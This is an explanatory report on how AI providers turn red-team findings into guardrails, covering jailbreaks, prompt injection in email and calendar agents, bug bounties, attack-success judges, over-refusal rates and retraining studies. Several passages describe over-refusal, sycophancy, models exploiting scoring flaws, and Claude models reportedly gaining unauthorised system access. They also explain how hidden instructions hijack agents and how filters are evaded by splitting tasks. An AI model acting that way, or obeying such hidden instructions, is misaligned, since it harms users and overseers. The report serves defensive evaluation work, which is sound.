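# How AI model providers turn red-team findings into guardrails and measured safety improvements, and why reported gains vary so widely

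## What red teams look for and what a guardrail can change

In AI red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave in ways its provider forbids. The provider is the company that builds the model and offers it to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s for exercises in which one side modelled the Soviet Union and a blue team stood for the United States. Computer security later adopted the idea of examining a system as an attacker would. In AI, a finding is a record of forbidden behaviour that is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it, and a guardrail is any measure that stops such behaviour. The provider must turn findings into guardrails and then show that the guardrails reduced the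 forbidden behaviour.

Some findings are fairly mild. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation, found it imitating the user's voice in its replies, which OpenAI had not intended.

Other findings involve a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a publisher's chatbot told to keep the ending of a detective novel secret might refuse to tell a reader who the murderer is, but name the butler when the reader asks for help with an essay on the murderer's motives. A universal jailbreak works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain (the threshold depends on the study), so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each question.

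In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads on its user's behalf. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, describes an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden text, and the assistant treats that text as an instruction and puts the scammer's link into the summary. The user only asked what was in the inbox. The attack works because language models in general often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the data they are processing.

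### Who does the testing

A provider's own staff know how the model works and can start testing before outsiders have access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that such teams can have organisational blind spots. Outside experts fill some of the gaps. Ahmad and colleagues mention scientists who tested how well OpenAI's o1 models designed biological experiments, which a general tester would not know how to judge. Governments also take part. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes tests of cyber and weapons-related capabilities that the company runs with government entities and private firms, and several countries have set up AI safety institutes with their own testing programmes.

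Providers also pay bounty hunters by result. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that are not ordinary security flaws. Its scope includes prompt injections that can "reliably hijack a victim's agent". Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs through HackerOne and seeks universal jailbreaks that get past the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around its models. Software also does a growing share of the testing. Microsoft's red team built a tool, PyRIT, that generates variations on a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies, because manual testing could no longer keep up with the number of products.

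What testers find depends a good deal on which version of the system they test. An early snapshot without guardrails shows what the model can do, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that it does not represent the safety of the product people will use. Testers can examine the system with every layer of guardrails active only after deployment, when users also have access to it.

In 2024 red teaming had no settled form. Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six publicly reported exercises, including those on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. Purposes ranged from finding specific national-security risks to finding anything a tester might consider "harmful". Crowdworkers and conference visitors had perhaps 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. Two exercises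 ran for six or seven months before release, and experts sometimes worked on versions with the guardrails removed.

All six exercises in the survey found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. The companies proposed or made fixes instead, often without giving specifics, and there was no standard for reporting how much a fix had helped. Outsiders often could not tell whether anyone had dealt with the problem. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red teaming is useful but that invoking it as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater". They relied on public disclosures, so the companies may have done more than they reported, but the criticism of their reporting still holds.

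People who did red teaming before AI have a different complaint, that AI red teaming is narrower than theirs. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and attended three public events. They found that in AI the term mostly means prompting a finished model and adapting to its responses. Military and security red teams also examine the organisation around a system, where many failures start. Most published success rates come from prompting exercises.

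### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can respond to a finding in seven places: the written policy, the model's training, the system prompt, the filters, tool permissions, usage monitoring, and the accounts people use to reach the model. Providers combine several because each has known gaps.

A written policy defines what counts as a violation. It blocks nothing by itself, but the people who build and test every other guardrail need that definition. Anthropic has outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety test its policies by giving the model difficult prompts. Before the 2024 US election, it worked this way with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to examine when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner pointing users to authoritative sources.

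Training changes how the model itself responds. Developers show it examples of good refusals, or reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer, and it learns to decline direct requests for forbidden content. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capability in place, so a model may still comply when someone rephrases the request or splits it into steps. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can also undo the effect. Developers can instead try to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering the training data, but the biology that helps with vaccines overlaps with the biology that helps with pathogens, and a model can sometimes piece together what was filtered out.

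The system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A provider can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model. Anthropic also adds instructions to it mid-conversation when a detector flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. But the model receives these instructions as text, so the same confusion between instructions and data that allows prompt injection also weakens them.

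A filter is a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It can catch a bad answer that the model's own training failed to prevent. A probe, which classifies the model's internal activations, needs the least computation of any filter and adds almost no delay, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new model. Filters that are language models take more computing time, and an attacker may get past a prompted one by dividing a task into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. Any filter can also be set too strictly, so that it blocks harmless requests from ordinary users.

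Tool permissions matter once a model can take actions as well as write text. The provider can run the model in a sealed environment, cut off its network access or require a person's approval before it executes code. These controls limit the damage an agent can do when the other layers fail, though they don't stop it from writing harmful text. They also depend on the containment holding, which is not guaranteed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

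Monitoring many conversations and accounts can reveal patterns that no single message would, such as an influence campaign made up of individually harmless posts. It mostly detects abuse after it has happened, and it requires the company to keep records that users might not want kept. Control over accounts lets a provider ban an abuser or reserve a less restricted model for verified researchers, but a banned user can return under another name. A company that publishes its model's weights, so that anyone can run a copy, loses most of its ability to filter, monitor or restrict the use of those copies.

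Microsoft's team says that these measures together reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it, so the realistic aim is to make an attack take more resources than it is worth. Anthropic similarly describes the safeguards at its ASL-3 level, a stricter tier of protection for more capable models. It says red-team results indicate that the real-time defences "substantially increase the time and skill" an attacker needs.

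Turning red-team findings into guardrails is a repeating cycle. After a red team finds a failure, engineers work out which layer of the system let it through and change that layer or another one. Testers then repeat the test and check whether the change has broken anything else. Someone decides whether to release the system, and monitoring after release supplies the next round of findings. Separate groups often handle these steps. At Microsoft, for example, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams build the remedies. Anthropic followed this cycle with its computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer. Evaluation before launch suggested that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so the company added new detection methods, protections against prompt injection and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts before launching it. Anthropic's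 account describes these fixes but gives no figure for how much safer they made the tool.

### Success rates, judges and false refusals

The usual measure for the remeasuring step is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been met in a test. If a red team tries 200 goals and meets 12, the rate is 6%.

The rate is easy to calculate, but deciding whether each response counts as a success is hard. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another AI model, and judges disagree. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges identical sets of responses. On the same 520 responses from Meta's Llama-3 model, one judge counted about 10 successes (1.9%) and another about 40 (7.7%), a fourfold difference due only to the choice of judge. A human annotator found 26. The stricter judge missed 16 of those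 26, nearly all of them replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. The other judge flagged 34 responses that the annotator did not count, and 32 of these appeared to be refusals. This judge reads only the response, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. There was only one annotator, so 26 is a reference point rather than a definitive count.

Disagreement of this kind is hard to avoid when people dispute how to define a harm and how serious it is. Of the 104 papers Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with such harms, of which hate speech is the standard example.

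A system can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so evaluators need to measure false refusals too. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests, such as ordinary medical questions, that the guarded system blocks or declines. If a system turns away 30 of 1,000 harmless requests, that rate is 3%. Without both rates, nobody can judge whether a fix that halves the attack success rate but doubles false refusals is worth having. Research papers seldom report such measures. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found only three that evaluated how useful the model remained.

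### Showing that a failure exists and estimating how often it occurs

AI red teaming began as a way to learn what could go wrong, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people increasingly use it to produce numbers. A red-team exercise can do the first without doing the second. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get all five of its biosafety questions answered without triggering moderation, and OpenAI (2026) later doubled the reward and made the programme permanent. A winning entry proves that a vulnerability exists, which is worth the money, but it does not show what share of attackers would find it or how often the system fails on requests in general.

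Bullwinkel and colleagues make the same point about a single harmful response. Model outputs are partly random, so the prompt that produced the response may not produce it again, and nobody knows in advance what similar prompts will produce. Testers have to repeat prompts to estimate how often a harmful response occurs. To find out how an image generator depicted secretaries and bosses, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of every figure by hand.

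A red team's log also can't be used to estimate how often a model fails. Testers look where they expect problems, and Feffer's crowdworkers looked for the problems that were quickest to find, so the proportion of successes in the log reflects where people looked as much as how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly when the team had little time or access.

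A fixed set of test prompts can estimate how often a model fails, but the results are less informative when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research lab of the security firm APIsec, works this out for a test of 520 prompts. Suppose a model produces some harm on either 1% or 0.5% of such prompts. The chance of seeing no harm in 520 tries is about 0.5% at the higher rate and about 7% at the lower one, so a clean result shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14, which is strong evidence. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean result are 59% and 77%, and seeing one shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. One harmful response among the 520 would shift the odds toward the higher rate by a factor of only about 1.5. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent,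 so a test set full of near-duplicates would provide even less evidence.

A failure that testers can reproduce shows that the system can produce the forbidden output. On Kaur's analysis, a test with no failures, whatever its size, is almost no evidence about whether it can. Providers go wrong when they confuse evidence about what the system can do with evidence about how often attacks succeed. If a provider patches the 12 failures from the earlier example and reruns those 12 prompts, it may well score 0 out of 12, which shows only that the patches hold against those prompts. To claim that the success rate has fallen from 6%, the provider needs to test a comparable set of goals that nobody used in building the fix.

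## Turning a finding into a written rule and a test case

Microsoft's team described a failure in which hidden text in a message made an email assistant put a scammer's link into its summary. A tester who reports only that "the assistant got fooled" gives engineers little to work with. They need to know exactly which system failed, how often it fails, how far the problem extends and which rule, if any, the assistant broke.

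### Recording the finding and repeating it

The tester first records everything someone else would need to reproduce the result: the model and version, the system prompt, the tools the assistant could use, the malicious email and the full transcript. Any of these can change the outcome. A model may refuse a request in the provider's own app but comply in another company's product, where the system prompt and filters are different.

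*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the user reached it and the location, since laws differ. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to a free-text box. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. A longer form gives the people who sort the reports more information, but it also discourages people from submitting one.

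When software runs the attacks, it can fill in most of the record itself. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that stores the prompt, the reply, the attack strategy, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, and a link to the whole conversation. The link matters because some failures build up over many messages, so the last exchange alone may look harmless.

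Next, the tester repeats the attack to estimate how often it works. If the scammer's link appears in 12 of 20 runs, the estimated success rate is 60%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts are required, which matters because an attack with a true success rate of 30% would still succeed in at least five of ten tries about 15% of the time. The threshold reduces the number of flukes reviewers have to examine, but it also excludes some attacks worth fixing. For example, a scammer who sends 10,000 emails with hidden text that works one time in ten still gets 1,000 poisoned summaries.

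The programme also excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for jailbreaks in areas such as biological risk. It may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

### From one prompt to a class of failures

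One prompt that works repeatedly is not enough to show a systematic failure. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference in which 495 people filed 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Judges asked whether each flaw was significant, supported by the evidence and in conflict with the model's documentation. They sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the reporter had shown only a single example of a known weakness and no sign of a systematic failure.

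Participants found this frustrating, so the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of a broader failure. People could mass-produce $50 jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for them. One security engineer started with single prompts and went on to collect $2,350, mostly by showing broader failures. The system also logged every prompt and reply, so nobody could make a case look stronger by submitting only the model's failures.

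For the email assistant, the tester might vary the language, the subject of the message, the position of the hidden text and the requested action, one at a time, to see when the attack stops working. If the attack works only in Portuguese, the model's training may have a gap. If it works in every variation, the assistant probably treats anything in an email as a possible instruction. The team also uses the variations as its first test cases and keeps some of them out of the material it uses to build the fix.

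Mozilla's AI security team, 0DIN, turns bounty reports into tests that other companies can run. Its announcement, *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, describes a free scanner with 179 community probes, or packaged attacks, in 35 vulnerability families, plus six drawn exclusively from its bounty programme. A separate scoring library measures how much prohibited content each reply contains. Only a paid edition includes the nearly 500 further probes that 0DIN has not yet disclosed publicly. Once a probe is published, anyone can test a system against that attack, but a provider can also patch only that exact attack.

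The team also has to decide how urgent the problem is. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* assigns one of five severity levels based on the compliance score and the category of harm, but not on how often the attack works or how many people it could reach. A phishing link is far less severe than instructions for a weapon, but this attack needs no cooperation from its victim and could reach everyone who uses the assistant. The form that Longpre and colleagues designed helps with this decision because it includes early questions about whether a flaw has already hurt anyone and whether someone with bad intentions could use it.

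### Finding the cause

A poisoned summary can have several causes, and fixing the wrong one may do nothing. A simple check is to have two reviewers separately read the transcript and the policy and decide whether the assistant broke a rule.

If no existing rule covers a finding, the provider has to write one. The DEF CON organisers faced this problem before their event started. Nobody can show that a model violates its intended use if the developer has never stated that use, so the organisers wrote new documentation for OLMo that explained what the model was for.

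If the reviewers find a rule but disagree about what it means, the policy is ambiguous. For example, the rule "The assistant must not follow malicious instructions in emails" leaves open whether a request to click on a link is malicious. The rule needs rewriting before the model is retrained, because otherwise the training labels would contradict each other.

If both reviewers say the assistant broke a clear rule, the fault is in the system, and the provider can change the training or the filters, but it still has to find out which component failed. While judging reports, McGregor and colleagues discovered that WildGuard, the filter attached to OLMo, was set up more permissively than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, whereas a stricter setup would have inserted a fixed refusal. This left it to OLMo,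 the model the filter was supposed to check, whether to refuse, and retraining OLMo would not have changed the setup.

The product may also give the model too much permission. If the email assistant can open links or send messages without asking the user, a single model error becomes an action in the user's name. The provider then needs to restrict those tools, whether or not it also changes the rule or the training. A finding can easily have two of these causes at once.

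### Writing a rule that two people apply alike

The rule "The assistant must not follow instructions in emails" is ambiguous. A cautious labeller might mark a summary that reads "Anna asks you to send the figures by Friday" as a violation, even though it is what the user wants. A better rule would be that a summary may report a sender's request if it attributes the request to the sender, but may not present it as the assistant's own advice or include a link the user cannot see in the original message.

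The rule is easier to apply with an example of what it permits and one of what it forbids. The assistant may write "The sender asks you to confirm your bank details", but not "You need to confirm your bank details" followed by the scammer's link. The forbidden example goes into the attack test. The permitted one goes into the test for false refusals, to check whether the fix has stopped the assistant from mentioning requests at all.

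Google's Gemini shows what can happen when tests leave out similar requests that a rule should not affect. Singh and colleagues recount that Gemini produced images of multiracial Nazi-era German soldiers in February 2024. Observers widely attributed the images to a hidden fix that added diversity terms to users' prompts so that, for instance, pictures of chief executives would not all show white men. That aim made sense for chief executives but not for German soldiers in 1943. A test set with both requests would have caught the mistake.

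Rewriting a rule doesn't settle every disagreement about what counts as harmful. The OLMo judges found that whether a reply was harmful sometimes depended on what the user intended to do with it, and that some content is illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Labellers can only apply a rule to what they see in the transcript, so they will sometimes misjudge the user.

### OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations

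OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company defined failures and then measured the fixes in three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI used conversations with real users, user research and deliberately difficult tests. For each area it wrote a taxonomy, which is a detailed guide to what such conversations look like and which replies are ideal or undesired. The emotional reliance taxonomy separates healthy use from signs that someone has become attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing.

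Besides changing the model's training, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The revision made some existing aims more explicit, such as not affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with mental distress.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal replies, commented on the approach and rated replies from different models. When they judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Those rates are less impressive than they sound, because people making yes-or-no judgments sometimes agree by chance. If the clinicians called half the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and the reported rates would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If they called only a fifth undesirable, chance would produce 68%, and 71% would be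 barely better. OpenAI published the agreement rates without the share of replies that clinicians called undesirable.

OpenAI's main claim is that replies falling short of its desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. Its account also includes two other sets of results.

| Area | Change in undesired replies in real use, against the August 2025 GPT-5 | Failures on OpenAI's automated test, August model and updated model | Change in undesired replies as graded by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
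|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | down 65% | 73% and 8% | down 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | down 65% | 23% and 9% | down 52% |
| Emotional reliance | down about 80% | 50% and 3% | down 42% |

For psychosis and mania, the automated test results imply that failures fell by about 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in real use and 39% in the clinicians' ratings. All three figures can be correct, because they come from different conversations and the clinicians' figure has an older model as its baseline. The clinicians' ratings are the most independent, although OpenAI recruited the raters and some clinicians in the same group helped write the ideal replies. Without their ratings of the August GPT-5, nobody can tell how much of the improvement they saw came from the update.

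The figures from real use are estimates of something very rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency. In a million messages, a detector that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would find 99 of the 100 real cases, along with about 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the results. Its definition is also broad and counts any reply that does "not fully comply" with the taxonomy, so a 65% reduction in such replies is not a 65% reduction in harm to users.

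OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how the findings became permanent test cases. OpenAI built new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance from cases its existing models had handled badly, then ran the earlier August model on them for comparison. The share of acceptable replies rose by 65 percentage points on the mental health set and 47 on the emotional reliance set. On the 11 older test sets, the changes ranged from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of 12.5. Scores on the two older self-harm sets rose by only 6 and 8.5 points, although the update also targeted self-harm. Part of the difference must come from the choice of cases, since a test made from a model's failures gives that model a low starting score. The same taxonomies guided the training and the grading, so the high final scores partly measure how well the model learned OpenAI's own definition of an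 acceptable reply.

Later work by OpenAI deals with risks that become clear only over the course of a conversation. So far it covers self-harm and harm to others.

### How instructions shape what red teams find

A red team's findings also depend on its instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single line asking for any bad behaviour to hundreds of words with definitions, examples and rules.

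They then tested the effects of those differences. They took five real sets of instructions, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable replies, and another AI model judged all of those replies.

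Instructions that included examples led to successful attacks 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Short and long instructions both succeeded more often than medium-length ones. The effect of detail depended on the target model and the type of harm. GLM-5.2, one of the more heavily guarded models, failed 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only about 5% of the time when they named a more specific kind. Changing the type of harm had an estimated effect on the odds of success almost as large as changing the model under attack.

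The evidence is stronger for the effects of harm type and level of detail, which the experimenters assigned themselves, than for those of examples and definitions. Examples and definitions came with the five original templates, so other differences between the templates could explain part of their apparent effect. The attackers were AI models, and human testers may react differently to the same text. A repeat of the experiment with a frontier model as attacker and as target produced the same main patterns.

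If a provider rewrites its policy after a finding and gives the new, clearer definition of harm to the red team that retests the system, the red team's success rate could fall without any change in the model. On GLM-5.2, switching from the general request for physical harm to a more specific one would look like a reduction of more than 60%. A before-and-after comparison needs the same instructions both times, and readers need to know what they were.

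### Where findings get lost

Many findings never lead to a fix. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming, at technology companies, contractors and universities. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a serious problem that late means delay and expensive rework. One contractor recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

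Another contractor's team tested a weather prediction system and paused the sensors connected to it. Managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The testers had found a real problem and traced it to the system's architecture, but the defenders had no means of repairing it.

Other findings are lost because nobody looks for them. An expert testing a government chatbot wrote prompts to see whether it would repeat words from a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. The exercise did not cover harms that involve none of those words. His manager also told the team to avoid any strategy already documented online, assuming the engineers would have blocked it. If they had not, or if a later update had undone the fix, the test would have missed the problem. The interviews come from a small group, more than half of whom had under a year's experience, so they illustrate how findings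 are lost but can't establish how often.

Members of the public have even less influence over what happens next. At the events Singh and colleagues studied, participants could evaluate only systems that companies had already built and could not directly shape those still in development. Interviewees also disagreed about who should define bad behaviour. One industry practitioner attributed the disputes to "uncertainty with what we desire to begin with".

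A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on several others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Whoever finds such a flaw usually has to fill in a separate form for each company. Only two of the 12 reporting systems, those of Google and the vulnerability coordinator CERT, asked whether the reporter had made the flaw public or was about to. The organisations running the others could be treating a report as confidential while the attack was already circulating on social media.

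## Retraining the model on what the red team found

If the fault is in the model's behaviour and a clear rule covers it, the provider can retrain the model on the finding. The simplest approach would be to write the answer the model should have given to the red team's prompt and train on that pair. The model would then probably handle that prompt correctly but fail on a reworded version. It might also start refusing harmless requests that use the same words. Most of the work in retraining goes into preventing these two outcomes.

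### Turning one failure into training data

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out the whole procedure for a single finding. The agent starts from one example of bad behaviour and hypothesises why the prompt worked. It then proposes new categories of prompt, each differing from an earlier category in at most two ways, and measures how often each category makes the model fail before proposing more. Ten rounds produced roughly 50 to 60 categories with 20 harmful prompts in each, turning one failure into a thousand or more examples. With that much variety, the model can't do well in training just by memorising a prompt.

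The agent also writes 20 harmless prompts for each category that closely resemble the harmful ones. One failure Zhang and colleagues worked on was sycophancy, here meaning abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. If the user were wrong in every training conversation, the model could get a perfect score by never changing its answer. The agent therefore added conversations in which the model's first answer was wrong and the user rightly corrected it.

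The next step is to produce the answers the model should have given. Experts can write them, as the clinicians did for OpenAI, but this is slow. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini write its own answers. They took prompts that had fooled the model, added a temporary warning and kept the replies in which Gemini ignored the attacker. A classifier then checked that each reply still did what the user had asked, because a model trained on bare refusals would learn to refuse. Gemini's own replies also resemble its normal writing, so training on them is less likely to make it worse at other tasks.

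Developers commonly train on this material in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model's weights to make each word or word fragment of the preferred answer more probable. In preference training, they show the model a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and raise the probability of the good one relative to the bad one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. This requires no prewritten answers, but the model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

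Whichever method they use, developers mix in ordinary training examples so that the model doesn't lose other abilities. The right mixture is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues found settings that worked for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they tried the same settings with a random mix of examples on Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B, that model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 12% is barely better than guessing. The agent avoided this drop by devoting 85% of Llama's training to ordinary examples, but that left little training for reducing sycophancy, which hardly improved.

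Finally, the developers need a held-out test of cases they did not use for training. The agent set aside some prompts from the categories it trained on, as well as whole categories chosen because they were unusually complicated or different from the rest. Testing on the whole categories is harder because the model was not trained on any examples from them.

On the unseen categories, the retrained Qwen model gave in to the user 5.3% of the time and was wrongly stubborn 1.1% of the time. On a sycophancy benchmark written by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, but the gap between 5.3% and 42% suggests that a test on held-out categories is not fully independent if the same program wrote all the categories. The improvement on the outside benchmark is still substantial, and Qwen's scores on two tests of general ability barely changed.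 Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on an existing public dataset meant to reduce sycophancy, and its failure rate went up.

### Repeating the cycle at Microsoft and Meta

One round of retraining is rarely enough, because testers find new failures in the retrained model. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle for Phi-3, a family of small language models. The training team combined public safety data with examples based on the red team's findings, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. It used benchmarks to pick the most promising versions and gave them to an independent red team, which attacked them with direct requests for harmful content, known jailbreaks, and conversations that escalated over several messages. The red team's findings went into the next round of training.

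After several rounds, the models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of prompts the red team had used. Microsoft did not say whether it had kept these prompts out of training. Since the training data included examples written in response to the same team's findings, some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the test. The red team renewed its attacks during the cycle, but the 75% figure doesn't show how well the final models resisted attacks nobody had tried before. Testers of Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the series, found that role-play over several messages could still make it produce violent content, hate speech and fake news in all four languages they tried.

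The retraining probably made the Phi-3 models considerably less helpful. Microsoft ran the finished models on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79% and 12.4%, respectively. Meta's Llama-3-8B did better than Phi-3-medium on both counts, refusing 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones, so a model of that period could be about as safe on this test without refusing so many harmless prompts. Microsoft gave no XSTest scores for Phi-3 from before the retraining, so it is unclear how many of the false refusals the retraining caused.

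A year earlier, Meta had automated both sides of such a cycle. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained one language model to attack another over four rounds. They started with about 2,400 hand-written prompts and set aside roughly 700 for testing. In each round, the attacking model wrote new prompts similar to those that had worked before, and the target model answered them. Two automated judges scored every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The attacker was then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target on the answers that scored well on both measures.

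Ge and colleagues used the helpfulness score to keep the target model from learning only to refuse. When the target bluntly declined to write a tweet claiming that everyone in San Francisco takes hard drugs, its reply scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so they left it out of the training data. Helpfulness still fell by 3% to 4% on their own test set between the first round and the last, but it barely changed on an outside benchmark.

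MART's best-known result is an 84.7% reduction in unsafe answers on the held-out prompts, from 31.4% to 4.8%. The safety model that judged this test had also selected the training data, so the target model had in effect been trained for four rounds to give answers that this judge rated highly. The method clearly worked, but human ratings are better evidence of how much it helped. Human annotators found a fall from 17.2% to 8.0% on the same comparison, a reduction of about 54%. On a separate set of prompts from Anthropic, the reduction was about 74% according to the automated judge and 60% according to the humans.

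MART also shows why the attacker needs to be renewed. Between the first and second rounds, the rate of unsafe answers on the fixed test fell from 15.4% to 10.1%, but the success rate of the attacker's newly written prompts rose slightly, from 29.7% to 31.9%. The fixed test alone would have shown steady progress even though the model was no more resistant to new attacks. By the fourth round, the new attacks worked 10.2% of the time, about twice the failure rate on the fixed test. Ge and colleagues stopped there because the attacker no longer found enough failures to train on, and suggested that further progress would need other attack methods or human red teamers.

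### Training agents to ignore hidden instructions

More recent work applies the same cycle to prompt injection, which can make an agent act against its user. Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built test conversations in which Gemini had access to private data, such as a passport number, and to a tool for reading email or calendar entries. An attacker hid an instruction in the email or calendar entry. The attack counted as a success only if Gemini used a tool to send the private data to the attacker. Judges have less room to disagree about this than about whether a text is harmful.

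Google attacked Gemini 2.0 with several automated methods, collected many thousands of successful hidden instructions and used them to train Gemini 2.5 by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. After training, Google reran three of the attack methods from scratch so that each could search for weaknesses in the new model. Two of them, TAP and Actor-Critic, rewrite instructions in ordinary language, while the third, Beam Search, adds random fragments of text. The table gives the success rate of the best hidden instruction each method found.

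| Attack method | Email tool, used in training: Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | Calendar tool, held out: Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% and 53.6% | 100% and 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% and 40.8% | 96.8% and 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% and 4.2% | 98.6% and 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise these results as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average fall in percentage points, from about 89% to 42%. Relative to the original rate, the fall is about 53%. Neither average shows the most worrying result, which is that TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the tool that Gemini had not seen in training. Finding that attack took 2,160 queries to the new model, half the 4,320 needed for the old one.

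Before running the fresh attacks, the team had tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing hidden instructions written for Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The prompts involved five tools that were also missing from the training data, but the attacks were old. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there.

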